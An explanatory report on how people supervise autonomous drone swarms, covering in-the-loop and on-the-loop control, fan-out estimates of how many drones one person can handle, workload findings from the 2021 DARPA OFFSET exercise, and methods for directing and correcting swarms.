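# Human Supervision of Autonomous Drone Swarms and the Explanations Supervisors Need

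## What does it mean to supervise a drone swarm from on the loop?

A drone swarm is a group of small uncrewed aircraft that coordinate to carry out a task. Several drones can cover ground in parallel, and the group can keep working when one fails. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, lists searching for missing people as one civilian use. In one common arrangement, the drones fly and replan by themselves while one supervisor watches a screen and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers say this supervisor is "on the loop".

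In a hypothetical search for a missing hiker, four drones divide a valley into strips and fly along them, each running software that looks for people in the camera image. One drone's software mistakes a ball blowing across a field for a person, and the drone leaves its strip to follow the ball. In tests for *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed students simulated missions, including one in which a ball was mistaken for a person.

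### In, on and out of the loop

How much search time the mistake wastes depends on the supervisor's part in the decision. Under human-in-the-loop control, the drone needs approval before it may track anything, so it sends a picture to the screen and waits. The supervisor sees a ball and refuses, and the search loses a few seconds. With the supervisor on the loop, the drone starts tracking at once and the supervisor can call it off, so the search loses time until somebody notices the mistake. If nobody is watching, or nobody can contact the drone, the human is out of the loop, and the third strip stays unsearched until the battery runs low and the drone flies home.

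Requiring approval also risks delay. If the object is the hiker, the hiker may walk under the trees while the request is waiting, and with four drones the requests can pile up.

The vocabulary has long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still uses the terms in much the same way. Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was very limited, even with a human nominally on the loop, and the same reservation applies to a search.

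Borderline cases are hard to classify by picturing a person in or on a loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test instead: would the system still produce a decision without the person? If not, the person is a "gate" and in the loop. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the person is a "switch" and on the loop. The test distinguishes two similar displays. One shows "Track this object?" and waits for an answer, while the other shows "Tracking starts in ten seconds" beside a cancel button. An older scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps, but if the supervisor is looking at another drone, the object goes untracked under the first display and the drone starts tracking it under the second.

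The test applies to each decision separately, so one supervisor can hold several positions at once. The search drones might need approval to drop a first-aid kit but not to start tracking a possible victim, and they might swerve around branches too fast for anyone to react. A person can still set limits on the swerving beforehand, such as a minimum distance from trees, and adjust them after seeing how the drones behave. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. The technical difference between positions may be very small. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe an emergency-response system called DroneResponse, in which one permission determines whether a drone asks for confirmation before tracking a possible victim.

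A trained supervisor on the loop who has enough time may oversee a swarm better than one in the loop who clicks "approve" without opening the pictures. Baum and Laux argue that the second supervisor oversees nothing, so the positions shouldn't be read as a ranking by safety. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight around monitoring and intervening, and warn of an illusion of control when a person is responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm. People in that position seem to sense it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link to a drone crash.

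### What makes a group of drones a swarm

GAO defines a drone swarm as a coordinated group of at least three drones and up to thousands. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found no agreed definition, with some experts accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty. Its own working definition doesn't specify a number and requires only that the robots coordinate their actions to pursue a goal.

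Experts also disagree about how drones' coordination must arise for them to count as a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare a drone light show with a flock of starlings. Most people agree that the starlings are a swarm. Engineers tend to call the light show a swarm too, because the drones succeed in forming the picture, while biologists object that the drones' interaction did not produce it. Vega and Nowzari argue that a group's visible behaviour alone does not make it a swarm, and that the process producing the behaviour matters. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give an extreme case from the 2018 Winter Olympics, where an external computer commanded each of 1,218 drones and the drones made no decisions.

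How the drones are coordinated determines what a supervisor can inspect and change. In a centrally coordinated group, one planner on the ground or aboard a drone assigns each drone a task. When the third drone goes after the ball, the planner can give its strip to a neighbour. This produces a new plan that the screen can show. Losing the planner, however, can cripple the group unless another drone takes over.

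In a group with emergent behaviour, each drone reacts to what it senses nearby, following rules such as "keep your distance from the others and head for uncovered ground". *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) reserves the word "swarm" for decentralised groups of this kind. When one drone leaves, its neighbours may drift into the gap, though no program specifies the overall pattern. Such a group has no single point of failure, but it is hard to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out the group's behaviour from the individual rules. A supervisor can see the pattern on a map but has no overall plan to check it against.

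An article in War on the Rocks places hierarchies of "squad" leaders between these extremes, along with groups that settle on a solution by voting or auction. Real systems mix the types. In DroneResponse, each drone carries its own model of what it may do next, such as switching from searching to tracking, and contacts a central air-traffic service when several drones have to synchronise. The four drones in the valley are best imagined as working this way.

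As numbers grow, the supervisor can no longer steer individual drones under any of these designs and has to direct the group as a whole. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, it requested a flight plan for each one. But the drones chose their paths in the air, so the planners had to think in terms of a "box" of airspace for the whole swarm.

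### How a supervisor intervenes

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang name four typical forms of intervention, and the ball gives occasion for each:

- The supervisor makes a new plan, for instance by giving the third strip to the two nearest drones. Sometimes a fact is enough. In the river-rescue scenarios of Agrawal and colleagues, responders point out places where victims tend to get caught, and the drones change their search accordingly.
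- The supervisor overrides a single decision: stop tracking, go back to the strip. The drone remains free to track the next object.
- The supervisor withdraws a permission, so that the drone needs confirmation before it tracks anything else. This makes sense when the mistake is likely to recur, as in weather for which nobody trained the vision software.
- The supervisor takes manual control and flies the drone. Meanwhile the other three get very little supervision.

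Before doing any of these, the supervisor has to notice that the third drone has left its strip and understand that the object is a ball. A supervisor who notices the detour but doesn't understand what the drone has found can do damage, because the same override would discard the find if the object were the hiker.

The four forms differ in what else they need. An override takes one message and a moment's attention, but it has to come soon because time spent on the ball is taken from the search. A new plan takes longer to prepare, and the supervisor needs to know roughly where all four drones are and how much battery each has left. Withdrawing a permission can wait a little because it affects only later sightings. Manual control demands the most, since it requires a continuous link with little delay and a supervisor who can still fly a drone.

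Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar list. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the intention to reduce the risk. One of their examples of missing power is a stop button that does not work. A ridge between the supervisor and the third drone has the same effect, because the screen may accept the command "resume search" while the radio fails to deliver it. The autopilot may then follow a fail-safe instead. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe a standard one that returns a drone to its launch point when it loses the signal, which ends both the pursuit of the ball and the search of that strip.

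Sterz and colleagues include self-control on the list because overseeing a vehicle fleet can be so uneventful that the overseer's mind wanders. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues conclude that moving from in the loop to on the loop creates new types of error in the interaction between human and machine, and that a safety analysis has to include them.

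### Situation awareness, workload and automation bias

Researchers who study how people work with machines treat noticing and understanding as parts of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995. At the first level, the supervisor perceives the relevant facts, such as that the third drone has left its strip and is flying low over a field. At the second, the supervisor understands what those facts mean, in this case that the software has mistaken a ball for a person. At the third, called projection, the supervisor predicts that if nothing changes, the strip will stay unsearched and the drone will run down its battery over the wrong field.

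A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A supervisor who correctly sees the drone turn but wrongly concludes that it has found the hiker will expect a rescue within the hour and send the ground team to the wrong place. Such mistakes are more likely with more drones. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes operators switching between individual drones and the whole mission, often across separate camera feeds, maps and panels of flight data. The opposite failure is attentional tunnelling, where the supervisor studies the ball so closely that they miss a low-battery warning from the first drone.

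Workload is the demand that a task places on attention, perception and effort. It jumps if the false sighting and the battery warning arrive together. More capable drones leave the supervisor with fewer tasks, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the supervisor may then leave the drones alone for longer, lose track of the situation and get out of practice. Baum and Laux trace this concern back to "Ironies of automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. A quiet hour watching the valley therefore does little to prepare the supervisor for the moment the ball appears.

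Researchers measure situation awareness with SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), in which they freeze the display mid-mission and ask participants what is happening. They measure workload with NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire on which participants rate the mental, physical and time demands of the task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed.

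Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. For example, a supervisor reads "person detected" and calls the ground team, although the video beside the message shows a ball. If fog hid the object, the term would not apply, and accepting the report might be reasonable. Experience seems to offer limited protection. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, most of a small group of drone experts also accepted a false sighting. Sterz and colleagues point to the reverse error, in which people trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs.

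### Why explanations are a remedy with a cost

If the supervisor doesn't know why the third drone turned, an obvious remedy is to display the reason. The screen might show "tracking: possible person", the software's confidence and the image that triggered the decision. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang argue that a supervisor who knows the reasoning can judge whether the action fits the situation, which should help against both lost awareness and automation bias. In the valley, a glance at the image would be enough for the supervisor to judge the turn.

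While the supervisor reads an explanation about one of four drones, they aren't watching the other three. If two drones change course at once, the supervisor has only a few seconds to read both explanations. DroneResponse displays explanations automatically because missions move too fast for the supervisor to request each one, so the supervisor doesn't choose when they appear.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explanation, which gives the reasons for a past decision. The report found good support for transparency but was more guarded about explanations, since people under high workload generally cannot absorb long ones. It expected explanations to help mainly by improving the supervisor's understanding for later missions. It also cited evidence that explanations can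 lead people to rely on a system too much, even when they add no meaningful new information. A message such as "Possible person, high confidence" could have that effect on a supervisor who reads it without checking the image.

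## How many drones can one person supervise?

Published figures for how many drones one person can supervise range from one to more than 150. The low figures come mostly from experiments in which a person looks after each robot separately. The high ones come from exercises in which a person gives orders to whole groups, while software and often other people handle problems with individual drones. The limit is easiest to see when each drone needs separate attention.

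### Fan-out

Suppose each drone in the valley can search acceptably for 120 seconds before it needs the supervisor, perhaps to rule on a doubtful object, and each ruling takes 20 seconds. During one drone's 120 seconds of searching, the supervisor can help six others, so seven drones fill the supervisor's time completely.

Engineers call this limit fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it in 2003 from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. One full cycle lasts NT + IT, of which the robot takes up IT of the person's attention, so its share of that attention is IT / (NT + IT). In the valley this is 20/140, or one seventh. Fan-out is the number of such shares that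 fit into one person:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the drone the supervisor is currently helping. A driver can't neglect a car for more than an instant, so NT is close to zero and fan-out is one.

Fan-out depends on what performance counts as acceptable. If the search can tolerate a drone hovering idle for a minute, neglect time grows by a minute and fan-out rises from seven to ten, but the drones don't find anyone sooner. Similarly, Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can neglect a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. More autonomy may not help if it makes instructions harder to write, as with their example of a robot that reasons independently for long periods but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic.

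Neglect time was also hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places in a maze and timed how long they kept making progress. These times were much too long, because people stepped in before the robots got stuck. They intervened when they saw a dead end coming, or gave a robot a short, safe task because they didn't trust it with a long one. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time.

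In a series of races, eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. No one could use all 18 at once, so the average number in motion gave the fan-out. It was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With the route-planning robots, it reached 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A smaller display, which made people scroll, reduced the 5.1 to 4.0. Fan-out therefore depends on the person, robot, terrain and screen, and "one person can supervise seven drones" means little without details of the drones, terrain and screen.

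The formula probably overestimates fan-out for large groups, since it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide that time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should both take longer as the group grows. If this adds ten seconds in the valley, fan-out falls from seven to five. The races gave some support for this. When the robots were faster, people could keep fewer of them going, and the computed effort per interaction also fell.

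Designers still use the formula as a starting point. In preliminary studies, *FleetScape* timed pilots as they relaunched recharged drones, replanned routes and took manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS. Each drone needed one of these interventions about every 263 seconds, which led to a prediction that one pilot could supervise about ten drones. The researchers used this prediction to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for their experiment.

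### The cost of waiting

A supervisor can handle seven drones only if the drones need help in perfect rotation and the supervisor never pauses. If two need help at once, one has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the valley, keeping below that level would lower the limit from seven drones to just under five.

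Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting into the formula. Their waiting time (WT) covers the time a drone spends in a queue and the time during which it needs help but the supervisor hasn't noticed:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the valley waits 20 seconds per interaction, the formula gives 120/40 + 1, or four drones instead of seven. This works well for waits caused by unnoticed problems, because an inattentive supervisor does lose those seconds. It works less well for queues, because the supervisor is usefully busy with another drone while one waits. The formula then lowers the estimate because a drone is performing below standard, so it no longer reflects only how the supervisor's time is spent. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

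To measure the waits, they had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of a planning display. In the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, so the person was on the loop.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in an easier session and 72% in a harder one. The software counted a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed attention and the person was doing nothing. Adding the measured waits to the formula cut predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others. Automating the routine actions therefore reduced the loss but left much of it.

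One display, which warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, made things worse. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively controlling even four. The percentages are rough because three people used each display and the simulation ran several times faster than real life, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. The finding about where the time went is more useful, because a faster way of giving commands would have done little for people who hadn't noticed that a command was needed.

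### When one command moves many drones

The fan-out formula was designed for robots that work separately and need help one at a time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls such a group a fleet and reserves "swarm" for robots that have to coordinate. Several of the formula's assumptions fail when a supervisor assigns tasks to a swarm as a group.

The number of drones one person can supervise depends partly on whether each order serves one drone or many. An order such as "search the north slope" takes about as long to give to 20 drones as to four, provided software divides up the slope. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the person's effort in the terms computer scientists use for how the work in a calculation grows. The effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if the person must direct each one separately,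 but stays roughly constant if one order is enough for all of them. It can also grow faster than the number of robots, as when two robots push a box from different corners and the person has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. The paper reports that earlier work had put the limit for one person at eight to twelve robots, and gives this as a reason to stop commanding robots individually.

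Neglect times also stop being independent. A neighbour may take over a failed drone's strip before the supervisor has to do anything. But a gust or a lost radio link can put ten drones in difficulty at once, and the average neglect time doesn't predict this. In swarms with emergent behaviour, a supervisor can also do harm by intervening too soon, because the drones are still settling after the last command. Researchers call the benefit of leaving them alone "neglect benevolence".

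Even when a supervisor commands drones as a group, more drones mean more problems that need human attention. If each drone has one such problem an hour, and each takes a minute to handle, 60 drones fill the hour. How far group commands raise the limit therefore depends on how many problems reach the supervisor, and finding that out requires real drones.

### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

The most detailed measurements come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Two industry teams built swarms of small aircraft and ground robots and tested them at army training sites made to look like towns. At the last of six exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers fitted one team's commanders with sensors. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that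 one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The team had two commanders, who mostly took turns. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its virtual-reality display for three to eight hours a week. Their vehicles were wheeled robots and four models of quadcopter, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. In a typical mission, the team searched the town for information, located an important target and then secured it. The commander launched prepared plans and added orders such as "surveil this building", and the software could choose which vehicles to send.

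Printed square markers represented people, bombs and clues. An enemy marker could "neutralise" a vehicle by radio signal, and the vehicle then had to stop its task until somebody revived it. Cameras read the markers easily, so the commander mostly didn't have to make the kind of decision needed for the ball in the valley. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might mean more work.

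#### How the researchers estimated workload

The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate four kinds of load: cognitive, physical, auditory and spoken. Estimates of visual load came from an existing computer model, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined the five estimates into a score between 0 and 100, classing 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. Adams and colleagues had trained the networks earlier, on data from people who supervised one simulated aircraft.

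Twelve shifts produced data, four of them held in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles because of rain. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload and none were in underload. Adams and colleagues report the overload share as 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates.

Their abstract nevertheless describes the commanders as crossing the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are right, because the estimate crossed the threshold in eight of the 12 shifts but usually stayed above it only briefly. Overload totalled about half an hour in some 17 hours of estimates, and the longest burst lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

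The average includes many quiet hours, so a supervisor who is overloaded 3% of the time may still be overloaded when the swarm needs help. On 16 November, the commander had orders to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while official visitors watched. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with under 5% after the visitors left. Many of the peaks came while the commander was working out which vehicles were blocked and which had been neutralised, or writing new orders to get them moving.

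#### Did more vehicles mean more work?

In the shifts below, the estimates were only loosely related to the size of the swarm. The vehicle counts come from pre-mission briefings, so they include every available vehicle, whether or not it was moving. The commanders' own ratings use a scale from 1 to 100.

| Shift (November 2021) | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Mean estimated workload | Commander's own rating | Estimates in overload |
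|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 22.1 | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 35.2 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 118, later 81 | up to 125 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 27.4 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 28.7 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 0% |

The shift in the hotel, with 26 virtual vehicles, had the highest share of overload. It also had the highest mean workload estimate of all 12 shifts but the lowest workload rating from the commander, so either the sensor-based estimate or the rating was wrong. The estimate is more likely to be wrong, because its figure for spoken load that day was a model's average rather than a measurement.

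The estimates probably err in both directions. Visual load was given a fixed value, which cannot rise when the display becomes crowded, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, and Adams and colleagues think it inflated the estimates of physical load on the day of the visit. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, so they filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average of the good readings.

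Broken equipment seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of drones. The longest overload came on 17 November, when the mobile network kept failing while the commander tried to give orders to 30 virtual vehicles through a system that did not respond properly. Later in that shift, some of the older quadcopters began to fall, probably because of the wind. The display was receiving no position data, and about six minutes passed between the launch and the commander's first attempts to order them home. One commander said "We were flying blind" about another episode, in which the data lagged by half a minute or more.

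The same commander felt "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to choose vehicles. It would assign both real and virtual ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the crew on the ground. The commander then had to pick vehicles one by one, so each vehicle again took some of the commander's time, as fan-out calculations assume.

#### What the exercise established

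Despite the "100" in the title, no single commander had 100 real vehicles moving at the same time on any of the three shifts that Adams and colleagues analyse closely. On 16 November, the commander used 74 different real vehicles during the visit and 103 different vehicles after the team had added 30 virtual ones. Those are totals over a period, and many of the vehicles flew more than once. The largest group, 140 real vehicles, had two commanders, who together deployed 110 vehicles, counting virtual ones.

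Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but report no mission scores, such as the number of targets found or the time taken. They also report that enemy markers neutralised many vehicles soon after the launch on 16 November, and that in the final shift only one of five aircraft sent against a fortified target took off. Fan-out is the number of robots a person can handle *at an acceptable level of performance*, so without a score nobody can tell whether 50 vehicles would have done as well as 100.

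The exercise suggests that two experts who had helped build the system could direct a mixed swarm of roughly this size for up to three and a half hours, outdoors and with unreliable equipment, while their estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range. We don't yet know how an ordinary rescue worker would cope.

### Who else is at work

The other OFFSET team reported an even larger number from the same month. Taranta and colleagues describe one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They also list the people around that user, in five roles that the team settled into over several years of exercises:

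- The swarm commander sets the objectives and the plan but does not command the vehicles directly.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into orders for the swarm. This is the "one user".
- The swarm health engineer watches the network and the state of individual vehicles, and fixes faults remotely.
- The field operations officer is responsible for launching, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support personnel do the physical work.

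(Adams and colleagues use "swarm commander" for the person who gives the swarm its orders, which is the operator's job here.)

Taranta and colleagues write that each role matches the responsibility one person could carry without being overloaded, so directing the swarm, planning the mission and looking after faulty vehicles were together too much for one person. If the commander, operator and engineer all count, the ratio is 58 vehicles per person, excluding the people who change batteries. In an earlier project they cite, a team of two controlled 50 aircraft.

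The engineer's role matters most for supervision. When a single vehicle misbehaves, the operator can ask the engineer to command it or find out what is wrong. In the valley, the supervisor would similarly hand the drone with the ball to a colleague. So a ratio of 174 to one leaves out some of the corrections to individual vehicles that a lone supervisor would have to make.

Taranta and colleagues expect the field crew to shrink as the equipment improves, and attribute part of its size to short battery life and the safety rules of a test. For now, the physical work is considerable. The aircraft that Adams and colleagues describe flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. If a hundred of them were kept in the air, each flying for 15 minutes at a time, one would land every nine seconds on average.

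Teammates can also add to a supervisor's workload. Both commanders in Adams and colleagues' study said conversations with teammates added to theirs, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders. When the two commanders shared the swarm in the final shift, one felt the workload had fallen, but the other, who had to launch the plans and track what the partner was doing, felt it had risen.

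### What "one operator" means in 2026

The US military has since made it a goal to buy products that let one person supervise many vehicles. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, launched a challenge for companies under its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which reports a departmental announcement of 19 November, describes software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles across several domains. In its evaluation, the department looked for software that works with many makes of vehicle and helps operators assign tasks and understand what the vehicles are doing.

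A programme official said that it was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". This is a statement of purpose rather than an estimate like those made at Fort Campbell, flawed as those were. To compare the two, one would need to know how many vehicles moved at once, who else was helping, how well the mission went and how workload was measured, and the phrase "a single operator" doesn't specify any of these.

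### When the number changes during a mission

Even a well-measured limit would apply to a swarm of fixed size, but swarms rarely stay the same size because batteries run down, drones fail and replacements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked whether a swarm's size a moment earlier affects how hard the operator finds it to supervise the current one.

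Thirty-four people, recruited online, took part in two studies. Each participant watched seven-second clips in which simulated drones in four colours flew across a map in a flock. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. The participant then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the flock size either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the second, 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24 drones, and the size could change by as many as 16 between clips.

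After the flock shrank slightly, people tended to report a workload at least as high as when it had been the smaller size all along. Hunt and colleagues call this workload residue. After the flock grew slightly, the reported workload was equal or lower, as if people had eased into the larger flock. With 10 drones on the screen, a person who had just watched 12 would tend to find the task harder than one who had just watched 8. Small changes had little effect on accuracy.

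When the swarm size changed by eight or more, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, which Hunt and colleagues interpret as a kind of mental reset. Instead, people were now less accurate after a large increase, and somewhat more accurate after a large decrease, than when the size had stayed the same. Several participants said large increases were stressful.

The effects were modest, and the way people give ratings may explain part of them. Someone who gives a rating every few seconds may stay close to their last one, which would look like residue when the number of drones falls and like easing in when it rises. The practical advice to add drones a few at a time where possible seems harmless either way. Hunt and colleagues also suggest deliberately using a large change to clear the residue, which is harder to recommend given how participants felt about large increases.

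Several participants also said they felt relieved as soon as the number dropped. In the valley, a supervisor whose swarm has just shrunk from eight drones to six might feel relief and still find the six harder to watch than if there had been six all along. But the participants only watched, and never gave an order, chose between two drones in trouble or dealt with the consequences. Real software could also report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues expect that in practice most monitoring can be automated, and that people will spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with problems nobody has seen before.

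## How does a supervisor watch, direct and correct a swarm?

A supervisor can give one order to a whole swarm, fly a single drone by hand, or do something in between. To direct many drones with one order, the supervisor needs to know little about each one, but more decisions are left to software or to the drones' reactions to one another. If the swarm then does something odd, it is harder to work out why.

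### Ways to direct a group

A play, a term from team sports, is a prepared group behaviour, such as "search this area", that software assigns to suitable vehicles. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) mentions a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which people coordinated robots with plays and "audibles", changes called on the spot.

In the valley, the supervisor might call the play "search the north slope", and the software would send the two nearest drones with enough battery. The supervisor doesn't need to know where each drone is, but does need to know what the play assumes. If it assumes clear air, two drones sent out in fog will waste their batteries. Kolling (2017), in *human swarm interaction overview*, suggests that switching between prepared behaviours is easier to learn than other kinds of control. The hard parts are choosing the right behaviour, timing the switch and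 estimating the swarm's state. Software can also pick the wrong vehicles, and that risk led one commander at Fort Campbell to choose them one by one.

In a swarm whose members follow their neighbours, the supervisor can steer a few leaders and let the rest follow. The supervisor needs a sense of how closely the others follow and how long a turn takes to spread. If a leader turns too sharply, some of the swarm may lose contact with it and split off. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment that compared leaders with "predators", which drive robots away, and "mediators", which the operator places to shape the swarm. Operators with leaders gathered the whole swarm and guided it in one direction, but their workload rose. With predators, workload fell but the swarm broke into groups that moved in different directions.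 With mediators, workload stayed fairly steady.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) uses one helper robot to herd the swarm like a sheepdog. Participants either drove the helper directly or chose prepared motions for it, such as pushing the swarm from behind or arcing around its edge. They reported a lower workload with the prepared motions. They also wanted to be able to override these motions and drive the helper themselves, which would be useful when the swarm splits or scatters.

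A beacon influences any robot that comes within its range, so the supervisor picks a place instead of a group. A beacon over a stream would draw passing drones to search the banks of the stream. The supervisor has to guess which drones will pass, and the beacon may pull one off a half-finished strip. The supervisor can instead select a subgroup on the map and command only those drones, but this requires knowing where they are and what they are doing. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared the two methods with robots that forage for targets. According to Roundtree and colleagues' summary of this line of work, selection generally gave better results, but beacons became more attractive as swarms grew because they needed less operator input. In simple environments, the swarms did best without an operator.

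Taking over one drone is the most precise form of control. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), the user drags an object to its destination on a tablet and the swarm allocates robots to carry it, but the user can also select a single robot to reassign it or replace one that has failed. To take over a flying drone, the supervisor needs to know about nearby obstacles, the delay on the link and the task it was doing. Taking over a drone may also affect the rest of the group. If the drones follow their neighbours, one that the supervisor flies away by hand can unintentionally lead others with it. In a centrally planned group, the planner may still include the drone in its plans when it is no longer available.

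### Why more commands can make a swarm worse

Neglect benevolence, the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it another order, has some experimental support.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square. The field held 40 targets, and at least six robots had to detect a target together for it to count as found, so operators had reason to keep the swarm together. When the operator gave a heading, each robot misread it by a random angle, often tens of degrees. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. Averaging reduces independent errors by the square root of the number averaged, so if all 40 robots could pool their headings, the typical error would fall to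 about a sixth of a single robot's. Each new heading command introduced new errors, which the robots had to average out again.

Every participant did the task with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. People gave about 28 commands on average without a delay and about 18 with one, since they had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of each command. The swarm also stayed better connected when there was a delay. Walker and colleagues count this as support for neglect benevolence.

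The support is only partial, because people also found fewer targets with the delay, an average of 16.7 compared with 19.9 without it. With the predictive display they found 18.9, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay, and still gave about a third fewer commands. Frequent commands therefore seem to loosen a swarm, and people who can see where it is heading can manage with fewer.

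People could also tell the robots to keep a set distance from their neighbours. Compared with people who seldom did this, those who did it after most heading commands had swarms that were better connected and covered more ground but strayed further from the intended heading. Both groups found similar numbers of targets, so the right moment to intervene depends partly on whether cohesion or direction matters more in the mission.

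Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to send the next command. They proposed that software could calculate this time for the operator, since people judge it poorly. In a follow-up, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants could nevertheless learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays could help by showing the values the robots were converging on.

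A swarm's performance depends on how much its operator intervenes, as well as when. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators either let an algorithm spread the robots out or chose points for them to go to. The robots needed human help among obstacles and narrow passages, but operators who controlled them too much never gave the algorithm a chance to work, and performance fell. In another experiment, where a colony of robots had to choose a site, light influence from the operator worked well when the information about the sites was reliable, but heavy influence was better when that information was wrong or incomplete.

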